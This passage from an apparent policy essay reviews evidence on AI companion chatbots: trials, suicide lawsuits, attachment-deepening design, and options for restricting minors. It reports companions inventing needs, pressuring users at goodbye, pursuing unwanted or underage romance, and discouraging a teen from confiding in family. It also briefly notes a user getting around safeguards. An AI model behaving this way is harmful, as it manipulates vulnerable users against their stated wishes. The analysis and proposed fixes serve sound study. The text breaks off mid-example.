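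Reverse causation is the most serious problem. The researchers asked about in-person time only at the follow-up, in the same survey as current engagement and well-being. Their model assumes that chatbot use reduces human contact and that human contact raises well-being. The results could be the same if unhappy people withdraw from friends and then turn to a chatbot, or if another event, such as a move to a new city, changes all three. Adjusting for well-being a year earlier accounts for long-standing unhappiness but not for depression that began during that year.

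Another problem is that 63% of the original participants did not return. Most of them had left Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, which is not very worrying in itself. But heavier users and people with higher well-being were both less likely to come back, so contented heavy users were especially likely to be missing. Their absence could make heavy use look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the results statistically for each person's estimated chance of returning. That adjustment relies on what the first survey measured, so it can't account for someone who left because of a later breakdown or new relationship.

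### Users who say Replika stopped them from suicide

Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 student users of Replika in 2024. The students were lonelier than typical students but felt well supported. De Freitas reports that 3% of them, or about 30 people, said the app had helped prevent their suicide. Anyone considering withdrawing a companion app should take this claim seriously, because people in despair may tell a chatbot what they will tell nobody else.

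The survey cannot establish that Replika kept 30 people alive, because it had no comparison group and many people with suicidal thoughts never act on them. Those who credited the app were judging what they would have done without it, which is hard to know. The survey also included only people who were still using Replika, so it missed anyone who had found it harmful and left, and anyone who had died. De Freitas and colleagues make a similar objection to surveys of existing users, who may have differed from other people before they opened the app.

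The 3% figure also does not apply to other products, because it comes from students who had chosen to use Replika in the early 2020s, when it was a different program from a current general-purpose chatbot. The survey is reasonable evidence that some people experienced a companion as life-saving, but it does not reliably show how often a companion saves a life.

### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

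The public records of the two best-known deaths are mainly court filings. In a complaint, the plaintiff's lawyers give one side's account and choose excerpts from long conversation logs to establish liability.

Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, died in Florida in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he began using Character.AI in April 2023 and became attached to chatbots modelled on *Game of Thrones* characters, and that the chatbots had sexual conversations with him. She also alleged that he left his school basketball team and slept badly. According to her complaint, he told a character about his suicidal thoughts, the character later raised the subject again, and in their final exchange it urged him to "come home" to it. The company contested the claims, and the case settled before they were tested at trial.

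Adam Raine died in California in April 2025, aged 16. In their complaint against OpenAI, his parents say he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn and gradually made it his main confidant. They allege that it gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a farewell note. They also allege that OpenAI's automated systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. OpenAI responded in court that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he got around its safeguards.

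Both accounts of Adam Raine's conversations could be largely accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline a hundred times and still give a dangerous answer another time. Readers can learn from the logs what ChatGPT wrote, but not whether he would have lived if it had written something else. Suicide usually has several causes, and a chatbot could contribute to a death without being enough to cause it alone.

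We also can't tell from individual cases how common such deaths are. Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot and one in 10,000 of them would die by suicide in a given year for unrelated reasons. About 100 users would die even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of them would leave distressing conversations. Finding those conversations would not show whether the chatbot had raised or lowered the number of deaths, since any deaths it prevented would leave no such record.

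However, the trials do not contradict the allegations, because an outcome that affects one user in 10,000 is unlikely to occur in a trial of 155 people, or even 981. An operator doesn't need to know how often a failure ends in death before fixing it. If a chatbot discourages a suicidal 16-year-old from talking to his parents, the transcript alone is reason enough to change the chatbot. Banning all chatbot companionship for all teenagers is a much broader measure, and two deaths are too little evidence to tell whether it would prevent more harm than it caused.

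### Who gains, who loses, and what is known about minors

The evidence of benefit is strongest for adults who feel lonely at a particular moment and want someone to listen. Whether they become less lonely in general is doubtful. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 adults who used chatbots socially into five groups, from those who treated the chatbot as a tool to those who felt intimately bonded with it. People in the closer groups felt much more cared for and connected in the relationship, but the groups differed only weakly in general loneliness. Most of these adults named a general-purpose chatbot as their companion, so the pattern is not limited to companion apps such as Replika.

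People with few human relationships may be the most likely to be harmed by relational chatbots. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research showing that users with smaller offline networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and that such use was associated with lower well-being. However, isolated people often have lower well-being to begin with, so the chatbot may not be the cause. The evidence justifies checking on isolated heavy users and helping them find human company, but it is too weak to justify cutting off their access, especially since they have the fewest alternatives.

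Children and younger teenagers are almost absent from this research. The trials and the year-long study recruited adults or university students, and participants in the Jessie experiments averaged about 40 years old. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of research on young people and human-like chatbots, calls the evidence on mental health and emotional support "urgent and underdeveloped". It cautions that findings about adults do not automatically apply to adolescents, but treats those findings as reason to suspect harm because adolescents are at a sensitive stage of development. It describes narrowly designed tools that connect young people to human support as more promising than open-ended companions.

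Chatbots could help or harm adolescents more than adults. A 13-year-old who is still learning how friendships work may lose more by avoiding people, but one who is afraid to speak at school may gain more from practicing conversation with a chatbot. Researchers cannot tell which is happening from surveys of teenagers who already use chatbots.

Legislators and operators therefore have to set rules for minors mostly by judgment, but they could gather evidence to inform later rules. An operator that plans to restrict teenagers' access could first survey their well-being and time with friends, then introduce the restriction at different times for randomly chosen groups and survey them again. Teenagers whose access had not yet been restricted would serve as the comparison group, without the study assigning any child to use a companion chatbot.

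## Design features that deepen attachment, and how to change them

An operator that can't tell which of its users are vulnerable can still change how its chatbot behaves towards all of them. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of the same language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and personal, and had them talk to it briefly every weekday for four weeks. They created the versions by adding different multiples of a steering vector to the model's internal calculations. A steering vector is a set of numbers that pushes the model's replies in one direction, and a larger multiple pushes harder.

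People who used the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than people who used the colder ones, and about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better or worse. Attachment peaked at a multiple of 0.5 and fell at the warmest setting, which people liked less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 is at about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots are already fairly close to the setting that produces the most attachment.

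The topic of conversation also affected reliance. People assigned to discuss emotional matters relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more than those assigned to discuss politics, while a warm manner added only 2.7 points. Design changes can weaken attachment, but some reliance will probably develop with any chatbot people confide in.

### Features that users value

Because a chatbot is always available, it is the easiest place to turn when a user feels bad. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from Reddit posts that a language model judged likely to be by teenagers. One user valued getting support without waiting for permission or an appointment. Another had a panic attack after waking to find the site down. The search favoured posts about attachment and overuse, so the study shows how dependence can develop but not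 how common it is.

Shutting the chatbot at night would weaken the habit, but it would also take the chatbot away from people who have nobody else awake to talk to. Letting conversations end is a gentler change. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had romantic relationships with chatbots between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions ended nearly every reply with a question. When one man said that he felt better, his companion asked whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief". An operator can instruct the model to ask a question only when it needs the answer. Another participant told her companion that she wanted to go out and meet others, and it encouraged her but added "until then, you always have me". The operator can also remove lines like this, which promote the chatbot as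 an alternative to people.

Kirk and colleagues also tested persistent memory by randomising whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations, and this had no significant effect on most outcomes. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without. Access moved them about 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend instead of a tool. Memory could plausibly deepen attachment, because a remembered detail can feel like a sign of care, as it did to one of Chen and Hiniker's participants. Four weeks of short chats may be too little time for a shared history to matter, but these results don't justify removing memory from everyone.

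Users would miss a chatbot's memory if it were removed. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, people repeatedly reminded forgetful characters of past events and copied old conversations into new accounts. A better change is to let users see, correct and delete what the chatbot has stored, and to stop it from using memories to claim that nobody else understands the user.

A persona gives users a specific character to become attached to. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether the risk depends on the role a companion plays. They collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums and used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions between users and companions. They then used the model to assign each interaction one of ten companion roles, such as friend (36%), romantic partner (31%) or coach (13%), and to check for six signs of behavioural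 addiction: the chatbot dominates the person's thoughts, it regulates their mood, their use escalates, they feel anxious without it, it disrupts their life, or they try to quit and fail.

Chatbots dominated the user's thoughts in 32% of interactions when acting as "soulmates" and 29% when acting as romantic partners. Disruption of daily life was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). A companion's role is therefore a poor guide to its risk. Agarwal and colleagues, who reported these figures, suggest stricter rules for high-risk roles such as romantic companions, but a rule aimed at romance would not cover coaches.

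The figures are also weak evidence of addiction. The paper counts two signs of addiction in a post by someone who sent a companion a picture of a burrito and was then blushing and distracted at work. The most common of the six signs is using something to improve one's mood, which people also do when they phone a friend. The posts can't show that the role caused anything, and the model's labels for the signs matched those of human judges only 80% of the time. De Freitas notes that more people kept up the word games in the follow-up to the Replika trial, which also complicates the idea that companions are inherently addictive.

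A persona can keep its name, humour and way of speaking without pretending to have a human life. One companion recommended a restaurant to a lonely traveller and claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. Another told a user that its existence "was simply the truth". Operators can prohibit such claims except in stories the user has chosen to write. Making the whole persona cold is riskier. At the coldest setting in Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of those who chose to say a final goodbye felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

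Sycophancy deepens attachment by making the chatbot the most agreeable adviser a user has. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study told her companion chatbot that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and sought its judgment more often. Nguyen and colleagues found users letting the chatbot make emotional judgments for them in 13 of 114 transcripts. They suggest that when this keeps happening, the chatbot should ask for the user's view before giving advice, or offer several possibilities instead of one answer.

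Operators can overcorrect. One user in those transcripts felt blamed when a companion kept attributing her troubles with her boyfriend to her own emotional patterns. A chatbot can acknowledge a user's hurt and still say that her boyfriend may have a point, so operators should test for warmth and agreement separately.

### Invented needs, unprompted messages and unwanted romance

People feel responsible for someone who needs them, even when they know it is a program. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study said good morning to her companion each day and then had to swear repeatedly that she really loved him. When another said he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. One of the Reddit users felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*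 (2025) describes similar guilt among Replika users who deleted or neglected their companions, and reports that the companions made it worse by saying they were hurt or afraid.

Operators should stop chatbots from claiming to be lonely, jealous, hurt by absence or dependent on the user. Users lose little comfort from this, because the chatbot can still express interest in their lives. Operators should make an exception for fiction, since some people enjoy writing melodrama with a possessive character. That character may beg another character not to leave a castle, but it should not beg the user to stay in the app. If the chatbot cannot tell whether a goodbye is part of the story, it should assume that the user wants to leave.

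Unprompted messages extend the relationship into times when the user is doing something else. While one woman was visiting her boyfriend, her companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else and adding "I could be better". Another participant thought her companion's messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, but she still came to feel that the companion might be the one who needed company. Operators can turn such messages off unless the user asks for them, and write any that remain as plain notices from the app instead of appeals from the character. Users can still schedule reminders, such as one to practise for an interview.

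Some companions also turn conversations romantic without being asked. One added a note to an essay thanking "my human partner", and the relationship became romantic from there. That user welcomed this, but others did not. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a character set up as a parent that kept making the relationship sexual, and a chatbot that continued with sexual language after the user had said they were underage. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study told her companion to stop, but it apologised and then started again.

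Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions match the level of intimacy a user shows instead of always seeking more. To do this, the operator could store the role the user chose and require a clear request before making it romantic. The system should save any refusal and honor it in later conversations until the user withdraws it. Adults can still ask for romance.

### Pressure at goodbye

The most direct evidence of manipulation concerns the moment when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A chatbot therefore often has a clear signal that the user wants to leave.

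They then tested six companion apps by having a language model pose as a user. In each of 200 conversations per app, the model exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two coders classified the companions' replies. Across PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the 200 replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was manipulative, so companies can evidently build companions that don't manipulate users who say goodbye.

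The coders identified six tactics. The most common was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. The chatbots also claimed that they would be hurt if the user left, demanded an answer, hinted at something worth staying for, described physical restraint, and ignored the goodbye. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

An experiment with 1,161 US adults measured the effects of five of these tactics. Everyone chatted with the same GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one copied from the apps. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they were to stop using such an app.

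| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14-fold. The multiple is large partly because hardly anyone continued after a neutral reply, and the largest effect was about 80 extra seconds. People stayed out of curiosity or wrote back in anger, and enjoyment did not explain the increase. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

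The experiment shows that these replies delay people, but not that they make people more attached. Participants were paid, had only just met the chatbot, and said goodbye because they were told to. The effect on someone who has used a companion for a year could be larger, or smaller if they have learned to ignore such replies. In one case from Chen and Hiniker's interviews, a companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with it. She knew it wasn't a real person, but was frightened enough to avoid such relationships afterwards.

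Operators do not need proof of lasting harm before removing a tactic that overrides a user's stated wish and adds no enjoyment. They also can't rely on customers to quit over it. Hinting that there was something left to say kept people chatting longest, yet it made them no more likely to want to quit than a neutral reply did.

### One goodbye, three replies

Suppose a user spends half an hour complaining about a quarrel with her sister, then writes at 11:40 p.m. that she is going to bed.

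The reply that worked best in the experiment, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," could be manipulative. It contains no threat or insult, so a filter for abusive language would let it through. It works by withholding information, so the user has to stay to find out what the chatbot will say.

A cold reply such as "Conversation ended" puts no pressure on the user, but it could feel like a rebuke after half an hour of friendly talk. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some people felt worse after parting from the coldest chatbot, which suggests that this harm is real. The coldness also doesn't make the user any freer to leave.

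An acceptable reply would be "Good night. I hope things are easier with your sister tomorrow." It accepts the goodbye at once and shows that the chatbot has followed the conversation. It asks no question, holds nothing back and mentions no feelings of its own about her leaving. She can close the app without owing it an answer. The operator has kept both warmth and memory and removed only the pressure. (If she had been talking about suicide, her goodbye might itself be a warning sign and would need a different reply.)

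An operator can test this rule without reading private conversations. It can repeat the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, with simulated users saying goodbye in many ways to each popular persona. Finding no manipulative replies in 200 attempts would suggest, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1.5%. The test has to include characters written by users, such as the companion that threatened suicide, because an operator that checks only its own instructions would miss them.

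### Why session length rewards the wrong replies

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which bring in more when people stay in the app. In Chen and Hiniker's study, one woman's AI boyfriend would argue with her and block her. She used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay for more. A user in Namvarpour and colleagues' collection kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable.

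A company can end up with manipulative replies even if nobody there sets out to write them. Suppose its staff test two replies to a goodbye and keep whichever produces longer sessions. On the experiment's figures, the reply that hints at something left to say would lengthen sessions by 82 seconds more than the other. With a million goodbyes a day, that adds nearly 23,000 hours of use. A usage chart would show a great success, but not that most of these people were trying to leave. If the company repeats the test with other replies, it will keep selecting for whatever makes leaving harder.

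A developer that trains its model on ratings of single conversations will overestimate how much people will like a warm, relationship-seeking chatbot a month later. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for engagement after the first conversation, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. People never rated the warm versions as more helpful.

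### What to measure instead

The simplest alternative is to measure the chatbot's conduct. An operator can count how often it invents a need, makes an unrequested romantic advance, continues after the user refuses, or tries to keep a user from leaving, and set a limit on each before releasing a new version. The operator can also record how long people take to leave after saying goodbye. Some will happily keep chatting, so it is useful to compare this time with how long people stay when the chatbot gives a neutral reply to their goodbye.

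To see how a chatbot affects users, the operator has to follow the same people over time. Kirk and colleagues asked participants after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Each week, they also asked how sad participants felt when conversations ended. For 23% of participants, sadness increased while liking fell, a pattern that session length would not reveal. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. It is only a warning sign, since a small rise in sadness is far from addiction.

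Operators could also give a new feature to a random half of consenting users and, several months later, ask both halves about loneliness, sleep and time with friends. If the feature lengthens sessions but improves none of these, the longer sessions do not justify keeping it.

Automatic detection of overreliance is less ready for use. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether three open language models could detect their 14 behaviours in the transcripts from Character.AI and Replika. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it finds) into a score with a maximum of 1. At least one version passed their 0.70 threshold for 12 of the behaviours.

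| Behaviour | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Saying that only the chatbot can meet one's needs | 0.96 |
| Letting the chatbot judge emotional matters | 0.93 |
| Depending on the chatbot for comfort | 0.78 |
| Treating the chatbot as a genuine companion | 0.70 |
| Saying that one has no need to talk to others | 0 |
| Returning compulsively | 0 |

The detectors missed every case of the last two, which are among the clearest signs that reliance has become a problem. The transcripts contained only five cases of one and one of the other, so there was little to test. Compulsive return may be easier to detect from when and how often a person logs in.

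The detectors that did well in the test would also score lower in ordinary use. One message in five in the test showed the behaviour, whereas dependence for comfort appeared in only about 1.4% of users' messages in the full collection. A detector with precision and recall of 0.78 in the test would wrongly flag about 5.5% of the messages that don't show the behaviour. Among 10,000 ordinary messages, it would correctly flag about 109 and wrongly flag about 540, so only one flag in six would be right. The real figure might be somewhat better, because half of the negative examples in the test were deliberately difficult.

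Such a detector could still help an operator compare two versions of a chatbot, since the same errors would affect both. It might also justify asking a user a gentle question after a pattern has recurred for several weeks, but it is too inaccurate to justify locking anyone out. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the monitoring could become surveillance, and that companies could use the results to increase engagement. The users who depend most on a companion are also the least likely to cancel, so the team responsible for revenue should not have access to a list of them.

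## Choosing what to restrict and for whom

An operator that has removed manipulative replies for everyone still has to decide whether to withhold some features, or the whole product, from some users. Legislators face the same decision for a whole market. A stricter rule usually prevents more harm on the services it covers, but it also blocks more legitimate use by people who were in no danger.

### Seven options, from a notice to a ban

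The mildest option is disclosure, which means telling users that the chatbot is a program and what it cannot do. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* recommends that chatbots repeat throughout conversations about mental health that they are not mental health professionals. Disclosure can correct false beliefs, and its only downside for users is some annoyance. But most people ignore warning labels, as Ambrose (2026) points out in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank.

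Design changes for all users prevent manipulation without requiring the operator to identify anyone. Britain's education department takes this approach with AI products for schools, telling developers to avoid phrases such as "No one else will understand", according to the law firm CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026). The burden falls mainly on companies. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that a company that makes its companion safer on its own will lose users to its competitors, which is a reason to require such changes by law.

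Limits on certain features can target a known harm, such as sexual role-play with minors. Their drawbacks depend on the feature, and some limits would achieve little. Ambrose notes that a child can get around a time limit by opening a second account. Time spent may also be the wrong thing to limit. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. People who used it more often were no more likely to report that AI had normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief.

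Limits during a crisis restrict people only while they are at risk. The operator might suspend role-play, refuse to discuss suicide methods and offer a crisis referral. However, a companion chatbot may then seem to withdraw just when someone has confided in it. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of AI use in mental health crises, was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline".

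A separate mode for minors can remove romance and keep stories, homework help and some comfort. This mode requires age assurance, which reduces users' privacy somewhat and puts some adults in the minors' mode by mistake. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, one user left a platform after it asked for a face scan.

Excluding minors from a service also protects them from dangers on that service that the operator's tests have missed, but it removes every benefit too. Another user in the same collection had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost access to it because they were under 18. Others supported a ban on sexual material but objected to losing comfort and creative play along with it.

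Banning a type of product also takes it away from adults, and the type is hard to define. CMS reports criticism that Britain's planned ban for under-18s, which covers chatbots made mainly for sexual or romantic role-play, would miss general companion apps. Ambrose describes the opposite mistake in a US bill that was aimed at companions but worded broadly enough to cover ChatGPT and Siri. Because people also form relationships with general-purpose chatbots, a narrow ban would miss many of these relationships, while a broad one would take away assistants that people use for work.

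### Whether minors can judge the risk

Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* advises that nobody under 18 use an AI companion. This advice relies on three premises: people should be free to take a risk only if they can understand it, minors cannot understand the risk of using companions, and no safeguard short of excluding minors makes that risk acceptable.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and there is good evidence for the second, at least for younger teenagers. In Common Sense Media's tests, companions claimed that they were real and that they ate and slept. When testers said their friends were worried about their chatbot use, companions discouraged them from listening to those friends. Common Sense Media's survey found that 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to trust a companion's advice.

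However, that difference suggests that judgment improves during the teenage years. Ambrose says that children's deductive reasoning and grasp of long-term consequences are generally not fully developed until about 15 or 16, which is a better argument for restricting a 13-year-old than a 17-year-old. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a research review, also calls for standards that differ by age. It finds that children at the "preoperational" stage, roughly ages two to seven, are the most inclined to treat a chatbot as alive, but only 20% of the studies it reviews include them.

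Ambrose rejects the third premise and would rely on targeted safeguards and parents. Under the proposed "child flag" system, a parent would mark a child's device once, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark and block that content. Parents could also limit time, rewards and sycophantic language, so families could make different choices for different children. The parents and experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) considered a young person's maturity and intentions as well as age.

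But a child flag protects only children whose parents set it, and the surveys suggest that many parents don't know how their teenagers use chatbots. Parental tools can also be intrusive. EFF, a digital rights group, objects to a US bill that would require companies to build family monitoring systems, because families supervise their children in different ways.

Brookings would put the burden of proving safety on companies. It compares banning companion chatbots for children to recalling a product until the manufacturer has made it safe. This is reasonable when there is so little research on minors, but a fair safety test would also have to count the support teenagers lose during a ban.

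Minors' limited judgment justifies protecting them by default, with stricter rules for younger teenagers. It justifies excluding minors only if a restricted mode doesn't work well enough. Strict rules have some industry support. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly backed a ballot measure that would strictly limit minors' use of companion chatbots.

### Whether adults may choose their own relationships

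Some companies argue that they should treat adults as adults. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company planned to allow erotica for verified adults. The argument is that competent adults may take risks that fall mainly on themselves, and that loving a chatbot is such a risk.

This is a good argument against banning romantic companions for adults, especially since the trials found little lasting harm to the average user. But it is a poor reason to keep manipulation, because someone who stays in a conversation out of guilt has not chosen freely. Ambrose opposes rules against sycophancy partly because a study found that people prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad, but people who can't tell the advice is bad have not knowingly chosen it.

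People can also lose competence temporarily. Philosophers use the term "soft paternalism" for interfering with a choice only when it may be uninformed or involuntary, and only for as long as that lasts. Suspending a role-play about death while a user is suicidal fits this definition, but permanently locking the user out because of something they said last year does not.

Adults' freedom to choose doesn't oblige any one company to offer erotica. If one company declines, adults can use another, whereas a legal ban is meant to close every such service. Legislators therefore need better evidence than a company does before they restrict adults.

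### Whether a simulated bond deceives

Another argument for restriction is that companion chatbots express feelings they do not have, so users' attachment is based on deception. This argument requires users to believe the chatbot has those feelings, but some users say they know it is artificial. People also cry over characters in novels without being deceived.

People can feel guilty about neglecting a companion chatbot even when they know it is a program. Stopping the chatbot from pretending to have needs would help them more than another reminder. Young children, who may believe that a character is alive, need more protection than this change would give them.

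Companies sometimes deceive users more plainly. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Seewa AI, a companion site that told users their conversations were encrypted even though its founder could read all of them. People who accept that their companion is fictional may still object to a stranger reading their conversations.

### Whether restriction drives users to less safe products

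According to the Bureau, small developers began recruiting Character.AI's users after the company barred minors from open-ended chat. The founder of one new site, HereHaven, said its core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old and said of people leaving Character.AI, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it."

The substitution argument holds only if users move to other products, those products are more dangerous, and the extra harm there outweighs the harm prevented. The Bureau's reporting supports the second condition well. Many sites checked age only with a tickbox, and one popular character was looking for a "perfect suicide partner". OpenCharacter, another small platform, let users connect models whose safety training had been removed.

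The first is true of some users, but the reporting doesn't establish how many. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users and OpenCharacter claimed 100,000, while Blake and colleagues report more than 20 million monthly users for Character.AI. Some people may have gone to larger uncensored sites instead. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes a growing number of pornographic chatbots outside the well-funded companies. Without knowing how many teenagers moved to other sites and how many stopped, nobody can tell whether the extra harm outweighs the harm prevented.

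The possibility of substitution is still a reason to prefer limits that users can tolerate, to give them notice, and to enforce the rules against small sites too. But some teenagers will get around any age limit, including those on alcohol, so substitution doesn't justify abandoning restrictions altogether.

### Whether those most at risk have the fewest alternatives

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes banning chatbots, calls them a lifeline for people without strong support or access to professional help. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues partly tests this claim. Of the 202 adults surveyed, 71.3% were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication, so most had some access to care. Their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62.4%), while 30.7% cited the cost of professional help.

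However, people who have an alternative don't always feel able to use it. One in five (21.3%) feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that going into hospital would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease. AI was the only support for 16.3%, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The claim therefore describes a minority of these users, but one at particularly high risk.

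The same people may also face more danger from chatbots. Participants who had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about the same benefits as others, but 0.57 standard deviations more harmful chatbot behaviour. Among the 21 people who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year, 90.5% had experienced at least one such behaviour, compared with 44.1% of people without active suicidal thoughts. The survey can't show whether chatbots worsened anyone's condition, since people in greater distress may raise more dangerous subjects. It also included only people who had used AI for support, so it can't show how those who never tried it were coping.

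Clinicians tend to worry about what chatbots replace. The American Psychological Association tells people not to rely on chatbots for psychotherapy, in a health advisory quoted in the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026). Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm lab go further, recommending that companies either build adequate ways to escalate a crisis to human help or disable mental health support for teenagers.

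The 16 clinicians and advocates interviewed for *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* were less categorical. They saw turning to a chatbot as a way of seeking help, and one clinician wanted chatbots to direct people to suitable resources instead of acting as therapists. In the paper's survey of 53 adults who had used AI in a crisis, 60% said they then used a coping skill, sought professional care or talked to someone they knew. That is encouraging, but the survey had no comparison group, and only four respondents had been actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot.

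Together these findings favour making chatbots safer for people at risk and helping them reach other people, without first taking the chatbot away.

### Four hard cases

**A 17-year-old who uses role-play to write fiction** would lose a writing partner if minors were excluded, and would gain little protection if they use the chatbot only for stories. Two 17-year-olds in Blake and colleagues' study said Character.AI had helped their creativity, and others used it to develop stories for Wattpad, a site where people publish fiction. A badly designed restricted mode could also make the chatbot less useful for fiction. One young user complained that villains would suddenly refuse to murder anyone. A story mode could allow the violence found in novels for teenagers, exclude sexual content, and avoid building a lasting relationship between the character and the writer.

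However, fiction can become personal. Blake and colleagues note that Sewell Setzer was playing a character when the conversations turned to his own problems. The chatbot should therefore be able to step out of the story when the user seems to be describing real distress.

A 14-year-old with an abusive parent and no one else to tell is the hardest case for both exclusion and parental tools. Children in this position do use chatbots. The Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity, found that a quarter of teenagers in England and Wales had turned to chatbots for help, rising to 38% among victims of serious violence, according to The Independent's *Staggering number of teens using chatbots for mental health support*. The Decoder reports that in a British study by the charity Internet Matters, 23% of vulnerable children who used chatbots did so because they had nobody else to talk to.

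If the parent can read the logs, telling the chatbot about the abuse could put the child in more danger. Ambrose recognises this risk and opposes requiring platforms to collect children's logs for parents. The child needs a chatbot that lets them describe the abuse, explains how to reach a child helpline or a trusted teacher, and never alerts the parent to the conversation. It should not promise secrecy, because the operator may have to report abuse, and it should not present itself as the only one who understands. A restricted mode can do all this without romance or a lasting persona. If the operator excludes minors anyway, the page that turns a child away should at least show where to find help.

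An isolated adult with recurrent suicidal thoughts may belong to the 16.3% whose only support is AI. Permanently excluding this person could remove the one place where they talk about suicide, while unrestricted access could expose them to a character that encourages it. The operator should keep the account open, fix the behaviours that Varadarajan and colleagues asked about, and suspend dangerous role-play during a crisis. A daily time limit would be a poor substitute because the person might reach it on a night when they need support.

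**A widow who talks to a simulated spouse** is an adult who knows that her husband is dead. If the conversations comfort her, the case for stopping her is weak. The design still matters, though. Seewa AI sends absent users an automated message that begins "I miss you", and a message like that could be cruel coming from a dead husband. A character who says he is waiting for her could be dangerous if she becomes suicidal.

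A widow's chatbot of her late husband also affects the interests of their children and of the husband himself, who may never have agreed to it. Those interests matter more when the chatbot is public. Nolan describes chatbots on Character.AI that imitated Brianna Ghey, a murdered British teenager, and Molly Russell, who died by suicide at 14. A sensible rule would let the widow keep a private chatbot and let families have public imitations of their dead relatives removed.

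### A worked decision

Suppose an operator must choose a policy for two groups of 1,000 users: teenagers aged 13 to 17, and adults with recent mental health problems. For each group, it can make design changes only, add a restricted mode, or exclude the group. The figures below cover one year and assume the operator knows who belongs to each group. Most are invented for illustration.

- With no changes, the app would seriously harm 20 people in each group.
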